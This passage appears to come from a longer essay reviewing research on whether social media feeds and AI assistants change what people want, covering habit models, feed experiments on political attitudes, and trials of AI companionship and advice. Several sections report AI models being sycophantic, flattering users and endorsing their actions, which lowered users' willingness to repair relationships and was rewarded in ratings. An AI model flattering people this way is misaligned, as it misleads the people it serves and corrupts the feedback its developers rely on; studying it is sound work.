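Once the payments ended, both groups faced the same incentives again, so something about the first group must have changed. This part of the design comes fairly close to Bowles's test, although people were still using the same apps, and some may have altered their phones, such as by turning off notifications. The change was also fading, from 19 minutes a day to 12. If it kept shrinking at that rate, less than two minutes a day would remain after another twelve weeks, though two figures are weak evidence for a forecast.

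Allcott and colleagues don't need a change of taste to explain this. In their model, each person has a stock of habit s, which depends on past use x:

s(t+1) = ρ × (s(t) + x(t))

The number ρ, which is below 1, sets how quickly habits fade. A larger stock of habit makes each further minute of use more valuable. The payments shrank the stock, and it took time to build up again, but the parameters that describe people's tastes never changed. This approach is close to Stigler and Becker's, and it gives economists fixed parameters to estimate.

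The model also shows how structural assumptions can fail. The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance. People who plan ahead should have started cutting back at once, because a weaker habit would make the later reduction easier. But the early response was only 12% of what the model predicted for people who fully take habits into account, and might have been zero. Yet the same people had predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. They knew about the habit but acted as if they didn't, so a model that assumed foresight would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

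A second, independently assigned treatment measured self-control. The researchers gave 60% of participants a feature that let them set daily time limits on their apps, with changes taking effect the next day, and didn't pay them to use it. Over twelve weeks, this group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps, a 16% fall, and 78% of them set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

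People who pay to restrict themselves presumably want to use the apps less than they do. This fits the earlier model of two systems, in which people keep scrolling on impulse but would rather stop when they think it over. The time limits could work without changing anyone's tastes, because they helped people stick in the evening to a decision they had made the day before.

Allcott and colleagues estimate from their model that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. The estimate is more than double the measured 22 minutes because each extra minute today strengthens tomorrow's habit. It depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to costs. In *Digital addiction*, a summary of the research, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that the estimated excess is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over an hour for 32%. A developer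 who subtracted 48 minutes from everyone's usage to estimate how much use they wanted would therefore badly misjudge many of them.

The study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, with people who had answered an advertisement, and its surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. A bigger limitation for recommender systems is that the researchers varied payments and time limits but not the feeds. The habit could come from the ranking of posts, from messages from friends or from having a phone within reach, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributes.

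### Political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

The largest experiments on feeds have measured political attitudes. Two ran during the 2020 US presidential election in a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, they spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. There was no significant change in how far apart they were on issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics.

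*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested a change to Facebook's ranked feed in an experiment with 23,377 users. The control group kept the normal feed, while the treated group got one that ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Between late September and late December, these like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

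Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. This is a fairly tight limit, because an effect of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

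The treatment changed political reading less than one might expect from the headline figures. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and news made up about the same share. Posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced most of the like-minded posts that disappeared, so people didn't see much more from the other side. They also engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained, which may have offset part of the reduction. The researchers surveyed people while the altered feed was still running, so even if they had found an effect, they couldn't have told whether it would last.

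In work published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues tested the usual worry about YouTube, that its recommendations lead viewers step by step towards extreme videos. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site built to look like YouTube, using real YouTube videos and recommendations. Some viewers got politically slanted suggestions and others got balanced ones. Even heavily slanted suggestions had limited effects on people's opinions about policy. Because the exposure was short and people used the site only for the study, the results are stronger evidence against a rapid slide into extremism than against a gradual one.

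All this evidence concerns attitudes. An attitude to a policy combines what someone values with what they believe the policy will do, so it can change when tastes don't. Tastes can also shift unnoticed, because a feed might give someone an appetite for angry arguments about immigration without changing their view of it, and none of the political surveys described here would detect that.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

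The Meta experiments removed the ranking, or weakened part of it, for people who were already used to it. If a ranked feed changes people early and the change lasts, removing the feed later would have little effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching some users to the ranked feed and others away from it.

Users of X could choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Some people in each group therefore had to switch, and the researchers compared them with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. About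 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive figures for policy, Trump and Ukraine mean more conservative or more pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
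| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning on the ranking raised the share of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from 33% to 41%. It also raised the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable from 20% to 25%. The second column contains no statistically significant effects.

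The effects of switching the ranked feed on and off were unequal by more than chance would easily explain. If switching off simply undid the effect of switching on, the combined figure in the second column would be about −0.12, and the two figures would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, and the published estimates imply a standard error of about 0.05. The fact that only one result was significant doesn't establish a difference, since an insignificant result may just be less precise. Here the insignificant result was more precise, because three times as many people started on the ranked feed.

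The comparison is still between different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to match the two groups on such characteristics, and the results held up. But people who change a default setting may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as how easily they are influenced.

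The researchers' preferred explanation is that the ranked feed changed which accounts people follow. Someone who later switches the ranking off still follows those accounts. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. Among people newly switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These new follows made posts by conservative accounts 60% more common in their chronological feeds.

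This would explain a lasting effect without a lasting change in the person. The follow list works like a stock of habit stored on the platform and keeps supplying the same kind of post. To find out whether people themselves had changed, researchers would need to give both groups the same feed afterwards and survey them again some weeks later. Gauthier and colleagues didn't track people beyond the seven weeks, so they infer persistence from the unequal effects and from the accounts people kept following.

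The results are also weak evidence that tastes changed. Someone who sees many posts criticising Zelensky may come to believe new things about him, true or false, while still judging him by the same standards as before. A ranking of policy priorities is closer to a statement of values, but people may move crime up the list because they have come to think there is more of it. Partisanship and hostility to the other party, the measures most tied to lasting identity, didn't change in either direction. The X experiment matches the ones on Facebook and Instagram in that respect.

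Changing how prominently a feed shows hostile political posts can change how people feel about the other party. In another experiment on X, published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts up or down if they expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes. The experiment involved 1,256 people over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, warming when they saw fewer such posts and cooling when they saw more. The effect is small, but it came from reordering posts for ten days. It also suggests that a ranking's average effect can hide the effect of one kind of content.

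### What short trials can miss

Suppose a feed shifts its users' attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a month, and the shifts don't reverse. After five years the total is 0.6 standard deviations, a large change. But a trial that takes the feed away for three months prevents only the next 0.03. That is a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so they would very probably have reported no effect.

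Ethical limits on experiments make the problem worse. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded posts instead of increasing it because they thought an increase might harm people. Experiments that only remove a suspected cause are safer, but they are poor at detecting lasting damage that has already happened. Most people on a large platform have also used a ranked feed for years, so researchers have few newcomers to study. Even users with the chronological feed in the X experiment may have used the ranked feed before the experiment began.

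Experiments that randomise individuals also cannot detect effects that reach everyone equally. If ranking leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, people on chronological feeds see those too. If this makes both the treated and control groups 0.2 standard deviations more hostile, the experiment finds no difference between them. Allcott and colleagues say their own estimates similarly leave out the possibility that one person's use of social media draws in others. Many of the influences Bowles describes, such as social norms and the way people raise children, also work through groups and over many years.

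Lucas distinguished forecasting under an existing policy from predicting the effects of a new one, and a similar distinction applies to trials of recommender systems. A trial that changes the feed of a few thousand people leaves the platform's policy the same for everyone else. Its results can help predict what would happen if the feed changed for a few thousand more people, but they can be misleading about a change for everyone, because writers, advertisers and friends would then adjust as well.

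Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether remove more of its influence than switching off its ranking does. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These trials can't isolate the recommender's effect, since people who leave Facebook also lose their groups, their messages and a way to pass the time. But they suggest that a platform can have political effects that switching off its ranking doesn't reveal.

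If like-minded posts quickly made adults hostile to the other party, and showing fewer of them quickly undid this, Nyhan and colleagues should have seen a change during three months of a heated election. Given their null results, anyone who blames feeds for much of America's polarisation has to argue that the effect is slow, hard to reverse or spread across society. Each is possible, but that a trial could have missed such an effect is not evidence that it exists. Researchers could look for such effects by randomising the feeds of whole schools or towns, or by following new users from the day they join.

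## Whether AI assistants change what people want

Most people started using AI assistants only recently, so researchers could question some of them early on. In November 2023, a survey asked 1,500 people in 75 countries how they wanted an AI to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them took part again for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### What people ask of an AI

In those two years, the share of the 530 who used an assistant every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed each person their own statement from 2023, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. The researchers also sorted the specific wishes in the statements into groups. Only requests for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of people to 49.8%.

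These wishes are probably less stable than the 92% suggests. People like to be consistent, so it is easy for them to endorse their own words. The statements were also only two to five sentences long, and someone can still agree that an AI should be balanced after changing their mind about what counts as balanced. When the researchers let people edit their statements, 46.8% did. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but the average edit was 121 characters, or about twenty words. In a stricter test, people would write a new statement before seeing their old one, or would also judge a stranger's statement. If nearly as many people endorsed the stranger's, the 92% would be weak evidence about anyone's own wishes.

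Only 35% of the original participants came back, and people who had come to dislike AI may have been less willing to spend an hour testing it. If 60% of the 970 who didn't return would have endorsed their old statements, the endorsement rate for all 1,500 would be about 71%.

Also, nobody assigned these people to use AI more. Three quarters of them increased their use, but the assistants also improved and got more news coverage during that time, so the survey can't isolate the effect of using an assistant. A change caused by use could have cancelled out a change caused by something else, but if both were large, that would be a coincidence. The result is therefore still evidence against a large, general change in what people say they want from an AI.

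### Ratings that were still useful two years later

The participants had also rated answers from 21 language models in 2023, and Kirk and colleagues used those ratings to train new versions of a small open model. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings. Another also learned a short code for each person from that person's own ratings. A third had no extra training but received a written description of the person it was talking to. In 2025, participants talked to all three and to the unmodified model, without knowing which was which.

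| Version | Favourite after one reply | Odds against base, one reply | Odds against base, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.6 |
| Pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.7 |
| Written description | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.8 |

With an odds ratio of 1.46, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 59% of people would choose the individually tuned model over the base model. It predicts that only about 53% would choose the individually tuned model over the other tuned model. That margin was borderline statistically significant after one reply and clearly not significant after a whole conversation.

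So the old ratings still had some value. We can't tell how much they had lost, because nobody ran the same comparison in 2023, when the share could have been 70% rather than 59%. The small gain from individual tuning is also hard to interpret. Individual tastes may have drifted, people may never have differed much, or the roughly 46 ratings per person may have been too few to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that, if people returned to the same subjects as in 2023, a model trained on the pooled ratings might already have learned what people who ask about those subjects tend to like.

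Much of the advantage came from length. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters and the base model's averaged 306, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a person would choose a reply by 1.57. If length caused those choices, the extra 49 characters alone would produce an odds ratio of about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage and more than half of the individual model's. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant lead over the base model, and the pooled model lost more of its lead than the individual model did.

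In the earlier example, readers stopped treating length as a sign of accuracy once machines could easily write long answers. These participants had two years to learn the same thing and still favoured longer replies. They may like detail for its own sake, or they may still have been treating length as a sign of accuracy. The replies were also only about sixty words long, so an extra sentence may have been worth reading.

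Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they agreed with and flattered people too much. Another AI model judged sycophancy on a ten-point scale and scored the tuned models half a point higher. Holding length and other traits constant, ratings were about 2.3 points higher out of 100 for each additional point of sycophancy. Sycophancy would therefore account for about 1 point of the tuned models' lead of 4 to 6 points, compared with about 2 points for giving more specific answers. These are correlations, and people who enjoyed a conversation may have prompted the model to flatter them more. But they suggest that a preference can last for years and still be a poor guide to what people would choose on reflection.

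### Choosing an AI over a person

People who say how an AI should behave have usually accepted that they will use one. They make a separate choice about whether to turn to an AI at all, for instance after a bad week, and experience can change that choice quickly.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text chat. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in the other. After the chat, the researchers asked which kind of partner the person would choose next time. The table covers the 944 people in the main analysis of the two experiments.

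| | Talked to an AI | Talked to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI before the chat | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Would choose an AI next time | 70.1% | 45.5% |

The odds of choosing an AI next time were 2.8 times as high after a chat with an AI as after a chat with a stranger. The effect also appeared among people who had first asked for a person. Some of them would have switched to an AI anyway, but those who got an AI switched more often than those who got a person.

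Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. That is true in comparison with talking to a stranger. Compared with people's first choices, however, the share choosing an AI rose by only 2 points after a chat with an AI and fell by 17 after a chat with a stranger. Most of the gap therefore came from people who moved away from AI after meeting a person. (The two groups weren't identical to begin with, perhaps because more of the chats between people failed and the researchers excluded those.)

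Changes in belief could explain all of this. Before the chat, the people who chose an AI mostly did so because they expected a stranger to judge them. Those who then met a stranger found this fear exaggerated, and their ratings of how non-judgemental people are rose by one standard deviation. After a chat with an AI, ratings of its emotional support rose by 0.91 standard deviations. Even people who had wanted to talk to a person then rated its support as highly as those who chose the AI had rated it beforehand. People may value support and want to avoid judgement as much as before, but have learned more about where to expect each.

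People rated the AI more highly than a stranger for empathy and enjoyment only if they had asked for an AI. An automated check found no difference in how empathetic the AI's messages were to the two groups, so the gap seems to lie in how people received them. If a company trains an assistant on ratings from people who sought it out, and an employer or a clinic then gives it to everyone, those ratings will overstate how much the new users like it, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

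### A month of daily conversations

A preference stated right after a chat may not last, so Shi and colleagues also analysed a longer experiment they ran with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a person.

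| Topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 people | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

After adjusting for where people started, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were 3.0 times as high with personal topics as with non-personal ones, and 2.3 times as high with open topics. The odds of choosing a person were 44% lower with personal topics than with non-personal ones. They were also lower with open topics, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

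According to the paper's summary, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The open group makes this less clear, because it moved towards AI almost as far as the personal group, although only 9.6% of its conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Either a few such conversations are enough to shift preferences, or something else about free conversation has a similar effect. At the end, 72% of the personal group would still choose a person, and many would evidently choose both a person and AI.

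The non-personal group used the same assistant every day for just as long and barely changed, so general familiarity with AI can't explain the shift. The others had learned what it was like to discuss personal matters with an AI, and may have become better at it, which Stigler and Becker would count as a skill and not a taste. Giving the non-personal group two or three personal conversations at the end could help separate these explanations. If they caught up at once, the others had mostly learned what to expect, whereas a remaining gap would suggest a habit, a skill or a new taste. Given the five-minute experiments, they seem likely to catch up quickly.

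Many people also dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled. People who hated discussing their feelings with a chatbot had a good reason to leave, and presumably more of them were in the personal group. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, but nobody tracked whom they actually turned to.

### Wanting an AI, enjoying it and benefiting from it

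A person can want more of something without enjoying it more or benefiting from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured wanting, enjoyment and benefit in a trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the same model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the cold ones stayed formal.

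In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. A developer who collects ratings only after first conversations would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth by a factor of more than two. The relation between an assistant's behaviour and people's ratings changed simply because the same behaviour continued for a month.

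Signs of wanting didn't fade in the same way. People with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. At the end of the month, they were also 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference to this interest a month later.

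The warm versions had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, and the effect on social health was also close to zero. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but that benefit shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the early stages of dependence, and classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. In the same classification, wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. The random assignment gives better evidence. Warmth put about one extra person in every 23 into this category, or one in every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. The sadness measure also calls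 for some caution, because most of its rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI.

In a smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with either a companion chatbot or word games. They found no significant differences in loneliness or social health, but after one and two weeks, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with other people. A companion chatbot may stimulate the desire for company, or it may leave people feeling that something is missing, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which chatbots replace the desire for human contact.

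Closeness to an AI may also grow without any special design. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied assistants that adapt to their users. Over successive sessions, people in every group felt closer to the assistant, found it more useful and told it more about themselves, so the different versions of the assistant don't explain these changes. The study had no comparison group without an assistant.

### Assistants that always agree

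Sycophancy gives a sharper contrast between what people choose and what that choice does for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. After a single conversation, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

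Yet people trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score the sycophantic answers higher. People's tastes need not have changed to produce these results. Someone who cares about a friend as much as ever will be less inclined to apologise if they have come to believe that the friend was at fault.

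In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Over three weeks, those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The gap between how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. This is a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). Most of it appeared early, and it persisted.

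People in the sycophantic group felt more understood by the AI, but no more understood by other people, and they didn't become more open to being wrong. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that an AI that understands everything without effort makes friends look worse by comparison. This is perhaps the closest these trials came to finding a change in taste, because the friends presumably hadn't changed and people valued the time with them less. But satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and a person can also become less satisfied by learning that something better is available, which is a change in belief.

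In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have known fairly well what they were choosing. A developer can't assume that people will avoid flattery after trying the alternatives, though none of these 500 had seen what it might do over several weeks.

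All these trials share some weaknesses. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unlike those who don't. Participants also talked on a schedule, usually for money, and someone who opens an assistant at two in the morning because nobody else is awake may respond quite differently.

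### Values that shift for the length of a task

None of this shows whether an assistant can change broader values, such as how much someone cares about success compared with family. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published in advance) with 200 American adults. Each participant gave written advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. In one dilemma, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

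Only the second dilemma involved an AI. Three groups discussed this dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions didn't mention values. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma, so the experiment compared the effect of talking with an AI to that of reading points written by one.

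The outcome measure was personal focus, which is the weight people gave to independence, pleasure and success minus the weight they gave to tradition, security and the welfare of others, corrected for each person's tendency to give high or low ratings overall. Relative to the reading group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. People mainly gave more weight to success and status. Their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms, but it fell relative to their other values.

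By the third dilemma, when nobody had an AI, the differences from the reading group had nearly disappeared, ranging from −0.06 to 0.08. About a third of this narrowing happened because the reading group's own score gradually rose. With fifty people in each group, the estimates are also imprecise, so perhaps half the original shift could have remained undetected.

The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time might have caused some of the shift. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models' leanings, which earlier research found to match those of rich Western countries, may explain why all three shifted people's priorities in the same direction, but the experiment didn't test this. How highly people rated the AI didn't predict how much their priorities shifted.

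In terms of the earlier example, the conversation seems to have changed the weight v itself for a few minutes. Psychologists distinguish between the values a person holds over many years and those active during a particular decision. A conversation that brings up salary and promotion may make ambition more prominent without making the person more ambitious in the long run. But people often consult an assistant while making a decision. A person who takes the job during those few minutes will still have moved to another city when their old priorities return. Someone who consults an assistant before every major decision could therefore lead a different life without any lasting change in values.

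### Which preferences a developer can reuse

The evidence that preferences are stable comes from a two-year survey, and the evidence that they change comes mostly from randomised trials lasting between five minutes and a month. The findings don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different kinds of preference.

To learn how people want an AI to behave, a developer could reasonably start from statements people wrote two years ago and ask them for corrections. Ratings from the same period still predict what people will pick, but partly because people still reward length and flattery. A developer who wants to respect the statements may therefore have to train against some of the ratings.

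Old records are a worse guide to whether someone will turn to an AI or a person. A few conversations can change that choice in either direction, depending on whom people have just talked to. Since beliefs explain most of what the trials found, a developer could let people try both and then ask them again, ideally some weeks later. A rise in use would be poor evidence that people are better off, because warmth and flattery increased their attachment without any measurable improvement in their lives.

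When measuring broader values, the timing of the question matters most. A questionnaire straight after a conversation may record what the conversation brought to mind, so it would be better to ask people beforehand or on another day. It is still unknown whether years of such conversations change the values themselves. Researchers could combine the two designs to find out, randomly assigning new users to different assistants and then returning to them after two years, the interval Kirk and colleagues used with their panel.

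## Relearning preferences as behaviour moves

If people's choices keep changing, a developer could gather new ratings every month and refit the reward model, so that no estimate gets very old. Large recommender systems already work roughly like this. The economic forecasters whom Lucas criticised did something similar, and he discussed their approach in the essay that set out his critique.

### Forecasts from drifting parameters

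Lucas noticed that forecasters treated the parameters θ as fixed in theory but not in practice. If θ is fixed, every extra year of data helps, and unusual years help most. Yet forecasters rarely checked their equations against figures from before 1947, although annual data went back to 1929. They also re-estimated the equations often. When an equation had predicted too high a figure for several quarters in a row, they lowered its later forecasts by the average error. For the Wharton model, one of the best known, the adjusted forecasts were more accurate than those from the published equations.

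Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a model in which these habits make sense:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ξ(t+1)

Here ξ is a random shock, so the parameters change a little every quarter and don't tend to return to a fixed value. A forecaster who believes this should give recent data the most weight and old data very little. Cooley and Prescott found that this method predicted the near future well.

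The model's long-range forecasts are much worse than its short-range ones. Suppose households now spend 60 cents of each extra dollar, and random shocks typically move that figure by 2 cents a quarter. Next quarter's figure will probably be within a few cents of 60. But if the shocks are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so it reaches 20 cents after 100 quarters and continues to grow without limit. A model like this can have an excellent record of short-range forecasts and still be almost useless for predicting the long-run effects of a policy.

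Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people adapting to changes in the policies and conditions they faced. People usually adapt slowly, so refitting keeps models fairly accurate. Many practical advisers therefore hoped to rely on refitted models for the next few quarters and set aside the long run. Lucas called this hope "both false and misleading". A temporary income tax surcharge, for example, changes behaviour at once. Suppose a household with an income of $100 spends $90. If it expects a $10 surcharge to end soon, it may cut its spending only to $89. That is about 99% of its after-surcharge income, but an equation fitted last quarter would still predict 90%.

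Slow changes in behaviour matter too, because the government eventually has to deal with their effects. Lucas wrote that the Phillips curves of the time had roughly predicted the start of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed from it.

The developer in the long-answers example would face a similar problem. Suppose the assistant pads its answers a little more every month, and readers gradually stop treating length as a sign of accuracy. The gap in scores falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.6. A developer who refits monthly predicts that 73% of readers will choose the longer answer and finds that 69% do, then predicts 69% and finds 65%. Each forecast is only about four points off, so the reward model looks reliable. But the refits don't show that the padding caused the decline, and the developer can't use them to predict what readers would do if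 the assistant stopped padding, so would find out only after making the change.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

Some AI researchers have adopted much the same method as Cooley and Prescott. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. The standard version weights every comparison equally, while the modified version multiplies a comparison's weight by a number below 1 for each time step since it was made. If that number is 0.95, a comparison counts about half as much as a new one after 14 steps and 8% as much after 50.

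The method of discounting older comparisons was tested on data with artificial drift. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about global issues moved over 100 steps from typical American answers to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method picked the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored time. In another test, the labels switched suddenly from one automated judge to another. When the switch came late and affected most of the comparisons, the gap in accuracy reached about 20%. Without drift, discounting did no harm. Telling the model the date of each comparison, while still weighting them all equally, hardly helped.

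These are good results for a simple change, but a developer would have to choose how fast to discount. In one set of tests, Son and colleagues calculated the discount factor from the time of the switch, which they knew because they had created it. The factor was about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In a smaller simulation, a wide range of factors led to similar final accuracy, so the choice may not need to be exact.

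The mathematical guarantee is also weaker when preferences drift. Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's shortfall that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas the limits in standard results for fixed preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

More importantly, Son and colleagues fixed the labels in these tests in advance, so nothing the language model wrote could affect the drift. The tests show that discounting can follow a change, but they don't cover a change that the assistant itself causes.

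### Telling change from noise

Discounting old answers makes sense if people's preferences have changed. If their preferences are the same and they merely answer inconsistently, old answers are as good as new ones, and a developer who discounts them throws away useful evidence.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent people are by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight characteristics, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons per session and could complete up to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention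 checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is more than random noise, because it was greater for comparisons that people found difficult, for people who considered more characteristics and for people who took longer to answer.

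Fixed preferences with random errors would produce the first of these patterns, in which people reverse their answers more often on close calls. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone whose scores for the two patients differ by 2.75 points will give the less usual answer 6% of the time, and someone whose scores differ by 1.4 points will give it 20% of the time.

Repeating a question within a session helps separate chance from real change, because people are less likely to change their minds in a few minutes than in a week. Someone who chooses patient A 90% of the time will give a different answer on 18% of repeats (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) by chance alone. If their answers differ on 18% of repeats within a session and 30% between sessions, the extra 12 percentage points suggest a real change. The headline figures of 6% to 20% pool both kinds of repeat, so they don't measure the rate of moral change.

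Other results from the study are better evidence that some people did change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that agreement between each person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people who were least consistent on both measures, the errors increased with the time between sessions in three of four tests, whereas noise alone would make a model equally inaccurate however far apart the sessions were.

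A model trained on an individual's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher among these 153 people than among the 147 most consistent. Retraining cannot remove all of that gap. If someone gives their less usual answer at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences will get a fifth of their answers wrong.

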